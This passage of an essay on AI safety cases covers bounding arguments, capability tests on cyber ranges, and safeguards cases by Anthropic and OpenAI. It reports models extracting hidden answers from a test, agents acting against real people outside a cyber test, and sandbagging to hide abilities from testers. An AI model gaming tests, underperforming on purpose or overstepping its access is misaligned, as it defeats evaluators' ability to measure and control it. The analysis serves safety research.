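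If the model had included the lithium-7 reaction but underestimated its rate, the scientists could have varied that rate across a plausible range and seen the yield rise. Because the model omitted the reaction, no change to the other inputs would have revealed it.

A margin can cover a missing pathway only by luck. Doubling the predicted 6 megatons gives 12, which is still too low. Tripling it gives 18, which would have been enough, but nobody could have justified tripling it without knowing what was missing.

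The 6 megatons forecast for Castle Bravo was a prediction, not an upper bound, though the test is sometimes used as an example of a physical bound that failed. The bomb couldn't release more energy than its materials contained. To calculate an upper bound, the scientists would have had to count the energy from every nucleus that could react, including the lithium-7, whether or not they expected it to. Planners probably wouldn't have wanted to use such a high figure, since they would have had to clear a larger area of ocean. According to *The Black Hole Case*, the explosion affected ships outside the calculated danger zone.

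Missing pathways also cause accidents in industries with far more experience. Bloomfield and Rushby trace accidents of modern aircraft to mistakes made when engineers decide what could go wrong and what the system must do about it. They attribute none to a failure to check that the system met its safety specification. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the engineers hadn't dealt with the hazard of a fault in one of the sensors that measure the wing's angle to the airflow.

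The problem is worse for AI because people search for some of the pathways. Lithium-7 would have reacted in the same way whether or not the model included it. A hostile user tries one approach after another until something works, and a misaligned model might do the same. If an author has covered 99 of 100 ways to misuse a system, attackers may end up using the remaining one.

### How collider physicists covered unknown pathways

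Physicists have one method that covers pathways nobody has thought of. Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started up, some people feared that its collisions could create something that would destroy the Earth. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (LHC Safety Assessment Group, 2008) examined four candidates, including microscopic black holes and strangelets (hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into their own kind). It also considered cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been hitting the Earth and other bodies for billions of years. Some of these collisions are more energetic than any in the LHC. If they could destroy a planet or a star by any mechanism, known or unknown, there should be signs of it.

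The comparison depends on some theory. A cosmic ray hits a nearly stationary nucleus, so anything it creates keeps moving and might pass straight through the Earth. The collider's beams meet head-on, so a new object could be almost at rest and remain here. White dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough that they could stop objects the Earth might not, so their survival partly addresses this difference. The group also expected any microscopic black hole to evaporate before it reached the detector walls. If that theory is wrong and the black holes are stable, the survival of stars and planets still limits how quickly they could swallow matter. The group concluded that the black holes present "no conceivable danger", which is strong wording for an argument with this many steps.

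*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, which deals with an earlier American collider, combines similar evidence with a chain of conditions. Strangelets would be dangerous only if strange matter were stable in bulk, very small lumps of it lasted long enough to matter, and the most stable lumps had a negative charge, since positively charged ones pose no threat. The reviewers also thought the collisions were a poor way to make strangelets. Their natural experiments were the surface of the Moon, which cosmic rays have struck for billions of years, and interstellar space, where collision products end up in the clouds that form new stars.

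Looking beyond the Earth also avoids a selection effect. Any observer would find that their own planet had survived, however rare survival was, but astronomers would still be here to notice if distant stars were disappearing.

AI has no equivalent of the cosmic rays. The same argument for AI would require systems at least as capable as the new one, with at least as much access, that had already operated for a long time among people trying to misuse them. Experience with earlier models comes closest, and it may be good evidence for a new model that is no more capable and has the same uses. But a frontier model is meant to do more than earlier models. Attackers also improve with practice, so a method of misuse that failed for a year may work later.

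### What hardware and materials can cap

Physical limits apply to AI. Models run on chips that need power, data takes time to travel, and someone has to make whatever a model designs. These limits help a safety case when the harm grows in proportion to the quantity they restrict.

If a data centre can generate 1 million tokens (fragments of words) a second, it can write at most about 173 million scam messages of 500 tokens each a day. This bound is true but too large to reassure anyone. Capping the volume helps even less if the danger is a single 2,000-token answer that explains the missing step in making a weapon, because the centre could produce that answer with two thousandths of a second of its capacity.

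Network speed can provide a more useful bound. Suppose a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model, take up 1 terabyte, and the connection out of the building carries at most 10 gigabytes a day. A thief would need 100 days to copy the weights over that connection, and security staff would have 100 days to notice. If the thief can compress the weights to a quarter of their size, the calculation used a wrong parameter, the file size, and the time falls to 25 days. If an employee can carry out a disk, the calculation is irrelevant because it omits that pathway.

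Materials limit some weapons more than others. Someone making a chemical weapon can't produce more of it than their ingredients allow, so there is a maximum, as there is for a powder release. But the AI developer doesn't know how much of the ingredients the user has. Knowing this would help little with a contagious pathogen, because it multiplies in other people's bodies after release. The laboratory work, which may take months to produce the first small batch, delays the harm and may prevent it, but doesn't determine how large the harm is.

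Some mathematical limits also hold however intelligent the attacker is. A 128-bit encryption key has 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible values. A computer that tried 10^18 of them every second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. This limit applies only to guessing the key, so a capable attacker would instead look for a mistake in the software or persuade someone to hand over the key.

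The mass of a powder sets a fixed limit on how much can be released, but the number of chips doesn't limit AI capability in the same way, because the same chips can run a more capable model next year. A safety case can allow for such progress, as Buhl and colleagues did in their sample case, but the allowance is based on a forecast rather than a conservation law.

Other people's responses are even harder to bound. If an AI system publishes a false report that a bank is failing, the loss depends on how many customers rush to withdraw their money. A quick correction might reduce the loss to almost nothing, or the panic might spread to other banks. A safety case's author can't find a worst case for this by examining the model.

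### Building a ceiling

Where there is no useful physical limit, engineers can often build one. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how engineers define a region of operation in which a system stays safe, then use a separate device, called a guard, to keep it there. To protect a nuclear reactor, for example, engineers measure a few quantities such as temperature, pressure and flow, and the protection system intervenes if one leaves its permitted range. They don't need a detailed model of everything inside the core to do this.

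Bounding harm with a limit enforced outside the model is attractive for AI because nobody has to understand how the model works internally. A $50 cap on refunds is one example. For harms like excessive refunds, the bound can be low enough to use, so the lack of physical limits does not rule out a bounding argument.

A guard can prevent a harm only if the harm has to pass through something the guard controls and the guard can detect it from outside. A payment meets both conditions because a simple program can compare the amount with a limit. A written answer about chemistry does not, because its danger depends on what it means, what the reader already knows and what the reader will do with it. Developers may then use another AI model as the guard, but they need evidence about that model too. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards for tasks where checking a result is simpler than producing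 it, but finding a deliberately hidden flaw in a long computer program may be as hard as writing the program.

Small maximum losses can also add up to a large one. If a million businesses each use an agent that can lose at most $50 a day, the total could reach $50 million a day. A million human clerks would usually make mistakes at different times, but copies of one model have the same weaknesses, so a trick that works on one may work on all of them on the same day. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks can become intolerable when a system repeats them on a vast scale. They want companies and governments to examine representative everyday uses as well as the worst cases.

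### Choosing the worst case

Bloomfield and Rushby also object to how AI developers choose their worst cases. The safety commitments that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul appear to assume hostile surroundings, highly hazardous uses and catastrophic results. They consider it plausible to start from the worst case, but they find no explanation of how anyone selected these particular hazards. Other well-known studies had examined uses such as healthcare, law and education and identified very different hazards.

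Nuclear engineers have to justify this choice. They list design basis events, such as the largest credible tsunami or the heaviest object that could crash into the reactor building. Each event stands in for the milder ones of its kind. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it is hard to judge which events are credible, and that for AI it may be hard to list enough of them.

AI misuse is also often impossible to rank from mild to severe. A wall that stops a 10-metre wave will normally stop an 8-metre wave, so engineers can test the design against the larger one. A model that refuses an openly dangerous request may still answer five harmless-looking questions that together give the user the same help, so passing the most alarming test doesn't guarantee passing the others. Whoever writes the safety case has to argue that the chosen tests cover the remaining cases, and reviewers can dispute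 that claim even if they accept the test results.

### Whether an AI case could match the atmosphere calculation

In an online forum discussion of safety cases, one participant doubted that anyone would ever write an AI safety case as reliable as the calculation that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. The participant believed that most of the remaining risk in that calculation was that the physicists had made a mistake. Another participant expected that methodological errors alone would leave any AI safety case with a significant chance of being substantially wrong.

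A third participant guessed that a safety case could get the risk down to around 1–5% for very powerful, though not arbitrarily powerful, AI systems whose internals nobody understands, and called this level of risk horrifying. It is 10 to 50 times the 0.1% threshold that Clymer and colleagues offered as an example. These are opinions from a discussion, not study results, but the reason behind the first is sound. The physicists could test their theory of nuclear forces on simpler reactions, while AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting what a new model will do.

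Someone else in the discussion objected that researchers can't yet make a strong safety case for AI because they lack the skill, not because the subject rules it out. The atmosphere problem gives this view some support, since the 1979 calculation was more complete than the 1946 one. But the physicists of 1946 already knew they needed to measure how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, whereas AI researchers can't yet name a measurement that would limit how much harm a new model could do.

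## Arguing that a model is not capable enough to cause the harm

Even without a limit on the total harm, testers can find out whether a new AI model can do one particular harmful thing, such as break into a company's network. If it can't, the author of a safety case doesn't have to work out how bad the break-in would be. In 2024 most developers relied on this inability argument, often without writing it down. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote it out for cyberattacks. The authors worked at AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Without their diagrams and labels, the argument runs as follows:

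1. Anyone who uses the model to cause the harm has to take one of the routes on a list.
2. A model that could help someone along one of those routes could also pass certain easier tests.
3. Testers drew out the best performance the model is capable of, and it failed those tests.
4. The model therefore can't help anyone cause the harm.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true. The template is mostly about how to support them.

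### From a route to a test

Goemans and colleagues describe each route to harm by an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as a power company's computers. The non-expert might be a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks available. The next tier up is a cybersecurity apprentice with one to three years of professional experience. Under the template, a model gives uplift if it raises an attacker to the level of a higher tier.

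The developer must test at least the routes to harm that demand the least skill. If the model can't turn a data analyst into an apprentice, then according to the paper it is unlikely to cause serious concern through other routes. This is plausible but not certain. Experts can correct model mistakes that novices can't, so a model that is useless to a novice could still save an expert weeks of work.

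Next, the developer chooses test tasks. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string of text. One set tests whether the model can find weaknesses and another tests whether it can exploit them. To interpret the scores, the developer needs to know how people do on the same tasks with only internet search. If analysts score 10% and apprentices 40%, for example, an analyst who scores 15% with the model's help is still far from apprentice level.

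Testers may then give the model to volunteers in an experiment, or run it as an agent, with or without hints from a person. They need both kinds of test because a technically skilled attacker could achieve more by building an agent than by chatting with the model.

A test gives the strongest evidence about a real attack when it covers a step no attacker can skip. If every way into the power company's network starts with finding a weakness, a model that can't find one can't carry out the attack alone. Goemans and colleagues also accept tasks that merely predict success in real attacks. This evidence is weaker because a correlation found in earlier models may not hold for the next one.

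### Missing routes and misjudged tasks

The template divides attacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones, which are all the others. Nobody can write a test for an attack that hasn't been thought of, so for novel attacks the developer monitors how people use the model, promises to revise the safety case if something new appears, and keeps a procedure for taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues name two defeaters: the harm could happen faster than anyone can respond, and developers have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product.

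Feakins and colleagues object that the template offers evidence but no argument for its claim that the model poses no unacceptable risk of novel attacks. The objection is sound, because good monitoring is evidence only that the developer would probably notice such an attack.

Even the list of conventional routes may be incomplete, because governments keep some attack methods secret. The paper suggests that developers work with national cybersecurity agencies, which may know about these methods.

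The second premise fails if the test is harder for the model than the real attack. Developers who want to release a model have a reason to choose tasks it does badly on, so the template calls for outside reviewers to check the choice. Even an honest choice can be wrong, because testers usually rank tasks by how long they take people. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* points out that AI models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard.

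A model may also fail for a reason unrelated to the skill in question. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control equipment. The model got stuck in ordinary office computers before reaching the equipment, so AISI warned that the failure didn't necessarily show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. A month later, a newer version completed the whole simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

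### Getting the model's best performance

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. At the most demanding level, testers try many prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, build software that lets it work in repeated steps, and train it further on worked examples. They continue until the gains become small and the remaining failures no longer look accidental. Goemans and colleagues let testers do less when the attacker is unsophisticated. But a novice can download software that an expert has built, so they suggest that testers follow public leaderboards to see which techniques work best. Leaderboards will miss the improvements that some people keep private.

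A limit on how much text a model may produce can greatly change its test results. In AISI's main set of cyber tasks, each model gets 2.5 million tokens per task. Within that limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. A tester who had kept the limit might have concluded that GPT-5.5 couldn't reliably do the sixth task.

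Testers can't always safely give a model the resources an attacker would. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute let agents use the internet during a cyber test because attackers would let them use it too. In a few runs, the agents used it to act against real people outside the test. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and tightened the controls before resuming. If a model fails a test with restricted internet access, whoever writes the safety case has to explain why an attacker who gave it unrestricted access wouldn't get better results.

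### Hostile users and hostile models

The main advantage of an inability argument is that its author can assume the worst about both the users and the model. In their sample case, Buhl and colleagues claim that the system can't cause serious harm "even if it attempts to". Such an argument doesn't require evidence about the model's intentions or proof that a filter will stop every dangerous request.

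Pessimistic assumptions about users have a limit, though, because attackers differ in resources as well as motives. The template's top tier is a state that can spend up to $1 billion and several years on an operation. Such a state could train the model on a collection of software weaknesses that no tester has seen, so the tests may miss what the model could do for that state. The template also defines uplift as moving an attacker to a higher tier, so it doesn't count help given to a state already in the top tier, or to an apprentice who uses the model to attack a hundred companies instead of one. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge the problem of scale and ask for a better measure.

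Capability tests work only if the model tries, and a hostile model has a reason to underperform deliberately (known as sandbagging). An author who assumes that the model is hostile therefore also has to show that it couldn't have hidden its ability from the testers.

The template calls for training the model on correct solutions. According to the template, this should bring out any ability the model already has, because the model could resist the training only after a sudden, large jump in capability. Developers can look for such jumps by tracking how performance changes with size across a family of models. This defence could still fail if the worked solutions suit people better than they suit the model, or if the model learns the examples without applying them to new tasks.

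In 2024 the authors thought current models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, and considered sandbagging less relevant to a case that deals only with misuse. The second judgement is doubtful, because a model that can recognise a test could hide an ability during testing and then use it for a criminal, which would defeat a misuse case too.

### Why the argument was enough in 2024

These weaknesses mattered less in 2024, when AISI judged that capability tests were enough to rule out irreversible loss of control. The best models then could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. To escape human control permanently, a model would presumably have to keep itself running while skilled people tried to shut it down. Better prompts might have raised a 2024 model's scores considerably without bringing it anywhere near that level.

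The gap between what models can do and what they would need to do to cause harm has shrunk quickly. No model could complete AISI's expert-level cyber tasks before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

### How the bound expired

AISI's simulated networks, called cyber ranges, show how quickly an upper bound on capability can stop holding. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 computers. An attacker who already has access to the network must complete 32 steps to take it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The network has no defenders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. It should therefore be easier to attack than a well-defended company's network, so a model that consistently fails on it would probably fail against a real one too.

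| AISI's report | Model | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 16 of 32 steps on average, never completed |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 22 steps on average, completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
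| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | Never completed |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Completed in all 11 uninterrupted runs |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Completed in all 12 runs |

Before Mythos Preview, an author could have cited Opus 4.6's result as evidence of inability, but that evidence was weaker than it looks. A model with a 5% chance of completing the range would fail all ten attempts about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full-length run with Opus 4.6 cost about $85. An attacker with $1,000 could pay for 11 runs and, at a 5% success rate, would have a 43% chance of succeeding at least once. This assumes that the runs are independent and that a failed attempt doesn't alert anyone.

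A model's failure on an easy test can support a claim that it would also fail a harder one. This argument no longer worked for Mythos Preview once it had completed the range. AISI said that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks, but AISI couldn't say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones. Anyone who still wants to argue that the model is incapable has to find a harder test that it fails.

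AISI built harder ranges, including Zero Energy. This range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The Jakarta Post reports in *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) that it took five months to design, build and secure. The Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it, and the median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. Without instructions on how to proceed, the models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools. This result is awkward for the template because such behaviour could produce the novel attacks that a developer can't list in advance.

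The test was also easier than AISI had intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a mistake in the router's settings that let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer computers, a step the designers had thought unavoidable. The range had automated protection but no security staff, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the Windows security features. The deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

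AISI considered its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", since more money, better software or a human guide might have improved the results. Mathur adds in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the models had no internet access, which an attacker would have.

Irregular's earlier report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets, but that the capabilities observed didn't extend to successful attacks on fully hardened ones. This doesn't contradict the Zero Energy result, because the targets were different and Zero Energy had gaps in its defences. But an author who had summarised the earlier finding as "cannot attack hardened networks" would have had to withdraw the claim in December, even though the model had not changed.

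### When the tests run out

Testers can put an upper bound on a model's capability only if they have tasks that the model fails. They call the point where they run out of such tasks a measurement ceiling. This problem affects even the best-known measure of AI capability, the time horizon published by METR, a research nonprofit.

METR collects tasks and measures or estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It runs a model on them and fits a curve for how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. If the model succeeds on nearly all the long tasks, the results give little evidence of where the curve should fall.

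In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", meaning that it could complete about half of the tasks that take an expert that long. The uncertainty interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, and only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. If a dangerous project would take an expert 40 hours, this estimate can't show that the project is beyond the model, because the interval includes 40. Even the upper end of the interval wouldn't be a safe bound. A model that succeeds half the time at one task length may still succeed one time in ten at a much greater length, which may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

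AISI's time horizons for cyber tasks use a stricter success rate, 80%, but have the same problem. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt within AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate the horizons. AISI uses the limit to compare models over time, which is sensible, but it is a poor choice for an inability argument because it lowers the scores of models that might be dangerous.

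Testers must also decide which results count as failures. METR (2026) reported in June that its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. In one task, the model had extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting such a run as a failure lowers the estimate, although the model might have been able to solve the task properly. An author who wants an upper bound should count the run as a success, or leave it out and repeat the test. In a safety case about cyber capabilities, breaking into the test may itself demonstrate the skill in question.

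In November, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new evidence in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and in the rest of the title they describe the capabilities as "getting harder to measure". In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

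The new suite does include work that models fail at. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI capability, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such failures could support a safety case about AI systems that run their own research, if the route to harm requires that kind of judgement. They are much less useful in a case about cyberattacks, where a model can check for itself whether it has broken in.

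### Margins for later improvement

A model can become more dangerous after its developer tests it, because people build better tools and find better prompts. Goemans and colleagues allow for this by setting a conservative capability threshold. In the earlier example, where apprentices score 40%, the developer might stop relying on the argument once the model's help brings analysts to 25%. The 15-point gap is a margin for tools nobody has built yet and private data the testers don't have.

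It is hard to know how large the margin should be. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments. The model scored 62.7% with standard software around it and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own way of connecting to the model. If a safety case had treated 80% as the dangerous level and relied on the first score, its margin of more than 17 points would have been too small. Solving these puzzles is harmless, and the gap might be smaller or larger for a dangerous task, but a developer can't assume that a margin of a few points is enough.

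Further training raises the same problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation, explains that some people thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 because they had seen results for an early internal version. The April version was much stronger. A test result therefore applies to the version tested, so a developer who continues training needs either new tests or a margin that covers the extra training.

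Trends give a rough idea of how long an inability argument will last for a developer's next models. Suppose the best model can handle cyber tasks of up to 10 hours and the harm requires 40, a gap of two doublings. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could handle doubled every 8 months, which would close the gap in 16 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, which would close the gap in about 9 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend.

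Developers who publish a model's weights need the largest margin. Anyone can remove the safeguards from their own copy, and nobody can recall the copies if the safety case turns out to be wrong. The argument has to hold for as long as people use the model, whatever tools they build for it. In July 2026 AISI found that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It added that it had probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because its elicitation was limited. A developer that keeps its weights private can still use safeguards when it can no longer rule out a capability, and can write the safety case on the assumption that the model has it.

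## Assuming the capability is present and arguing from safeguards

Once a developer assumes a dangerous capability is present, the safety case depends on whether safeguards would stop people from using it. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind plans to rely on an inability argument at first and switch to safeguards for models that have dangerous capabilities.

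Developers often assume a capability is present before they know that it is, because their tests are better at ruling capabilities out than at confirming them. A model that gives bad answers to written questions about laboratory work probably can't guide a beginner through it, but one that gives good answers might still be little help to someone doing the work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges this asymmetry and explains that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence.

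### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its Responsible Scaling Policy matched protections to each model's capabilities in steps called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic had to move up a level if a model reached a capability threshold, or if Anthropic hadn't yet established that the model was far enough below one. The threshold here, CBRN-3, was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

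Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the reasons. The company had judged its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the threshold not to need the protections. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the weapons-related test tasks, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic was still evaluating Opus 4 at launch, and noted that determining a model's status takes longer the closer the model is to a threshold. The company also wanted practice at running the protections before it was certain that it needed them. It might remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

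ASL-3 required Anthropic to make the model robust to persistent attempts at misuse and to protect the weights from theft by sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* mentions more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. This limit is the same kind of bound as the slow network connection in the earlier example of stolen weights.

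Anthropic relied mainly on classifiers to prevent misuse. These separate language models screened users' requests and Claude's answers and blocked a narrow range of harmful information, at first only about biological weapons. Slower monitoring systems checked for attacks the classifiers had missed. Anthropic also paid outsiders up to $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets past the safeguards on many questions.

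### What the safeguards case for Opus 4 assumed

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is close to a public safety case. Anthropic committed to identifying the most likely paths to harm and putting significant obstacles in them. The report contains no numerical limit on risk because the company didn't think anyone could yet confidently estimate the risk of an AI-assisted attack.

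The best evidence came from a public challenge to get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Those four spent an estimated 50 hours each on average, and at least 33. But the challenge tested earlier classifiers. The ones Anthropic deployed covered biology instead of chemistry, and they were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic warned that they might be less robust. In automated tests, the deployed classifiers blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 disguised harmful requests about biology, although all of these were variations on 25 questions.

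Anthropic made a worst-case assumption about the model's capability but not about the attacker. It assumed that someone building a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and would pursue a kind of weapon that the classifiers cover. A jailbreak that works for only a day would be of little use to such a person. Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak to be available no more than one day in every five to ten. Even if that is right, such a jailbreak might be available up to 20% of the time, and the safeguards would be poor protection against an attacker who needed only an afternoon.

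Anthropic acknowledged that its protection was weaker against people who need only a little help. It provisionally left them out of its main analysis and said it had no confident view of how likely this threat was. The choice was reasonable, because experts had advised the company that most of the risk came from long projects. But it rests on an evidence-based claim about attackers, which a reviewer can dispute even after accepting the worst-case assumption about the model.

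### OpenAI's High rating for biology

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, has two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it can give a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse in place before release, and stronger security for the model.

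In July 2025 OpenAI applied the High rating to ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and runs code for its users. According to the *ChatGPT agent system card*, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and chose the rating as a precaution. It gave the same reason when it released GPT-5.

Outside reactions differed. *Risky Business*, from the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, called the rating an example of the precaution that new technologies need. The forum post *ChatGPT Agent* complained that OpenAI hadn't stated whether it had put the security controls for a High model in place, and that the standard was too vague for outsiders to check. Both points are fair, because the praise is for OpenAI's caution about the capability, while the complaint is about the safeguards, which a safety case depends on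 once it concedes the capability.

Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra exceeded the warning level on three of four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, two of which may have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI therefore kept the High rating as a precaution and noted that further laboratory studies might change it.

OpenAI's scoring was also pessimistic. Its models refuse some dangerous questions, so a low score may reflect refusals rather than a lack of knowledge. To account for this, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts each refusal as a correct answer. On one set of 60 questions, Astra scored 63%, below the warning level of 80%, but 90% with refusals counted as correct. This method covers the worst case for the refused questions, but not the chance that better prompting would have improved the other answers.

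### Astra and the Critical cyber threshold

OpenAI's decision about Astra's cyber capability was precautionary at first, but became a finding within a month. A model meets the Critical threshold if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

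OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its model Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. A High model needs safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it, whereas a Critical model also needs safeguards during development, because it could do harm from inside the company. OpenAI isolated its test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. It also suspended internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new controls.

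OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that by 1 September the company had enough evidence to replace "cannot rule out" with a definite judgement. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but it might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and, separately, gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

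The new tests showed that the model was Critical, so OpenAI needed the stronger controls it had spent some weeks building under the August assumption. If the tests had shown that the model was not Critical, the assumption would have delayed the company by those weeks unnecessarily.

For the release, OpenAI had to guard against both malicious users and harmful actions by the model itself. It trained Astra to refuse more, added monitors that can stop a task, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber capabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

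Astra refused 91.5% of OpenAI's test attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone would still not be enough, because someone who made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would succeed at least once nearly 60% of the time (1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59). The safety case therefore also depends on classifiers, account monitoring and access limits.

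The standard these safeguards had to meet is less clear. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August. OpenAI had suspended the Astra work that fell short of its new August controls and allowed some other work to continue. This was consistent with the 2025 framework only if those controls count as the specification it required. In September OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but it gave no level of remaining risk that a reader could compare with an acceptance criterion.

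### When the assumption is enough

An AI developer that assumes a capability is present still needs safeguards that would be adequate if the model had it. Similarly, the refund company could assume that every approval was wrong only because the payment system capped the loss. With adequate safeguards, the safety case holds whether or not the model has the capability, and the developer can release the model while the tests continue.

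If the safeguards don't exist, assuming the capability is present implies that the developer should not go ahead. OpenAI took this position in its 2025 framework on every Critical capability, including biological ones. A developer that wants to publish a model's weights faces a similar problem, because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards.

A developer in this position has a strong incentive to find that the model is below the threshold. The incentive is weaker when good safeguards are already running, because the developer then loses little by admitting that its tests are inconclusive. This may be the best practical argument for building safeguards early, as Anthropic did.

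The assumed capability must also be at least as great as the real one. Safeguards that delay a novice for 50 hours may hardly slow a well-funded team of experts, and such a team could use a stronger model to do far more damage. So a developer that assumes one level of capability still has to show that the model hasn't reached the next.

### Ruling out the next level

Anthropic's policy allowed it to release Opus 4 under ASL-3 only after determining that the model didn't need ASL-4. Its more recent thresholds follow the same pattern. CB-1 covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, so its case for the model combines a safeguards argument at the first threshold with an inability argument at the second. If the inability argument fails, the safeguards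 may be too weak even if they work as designed.

The published biology results for Astra are an example of such an inability argument. OpenAI assumed that the model was High and tested whether it was Critical, meaning that it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or carry out the whole engineering process without human intervention. Four tests measured skills that might contribute to either ability, using unpublished laboratory data or data held by a partner company.

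| What the model had to predict | Warning level | Best Astra result |
|---|---|---|
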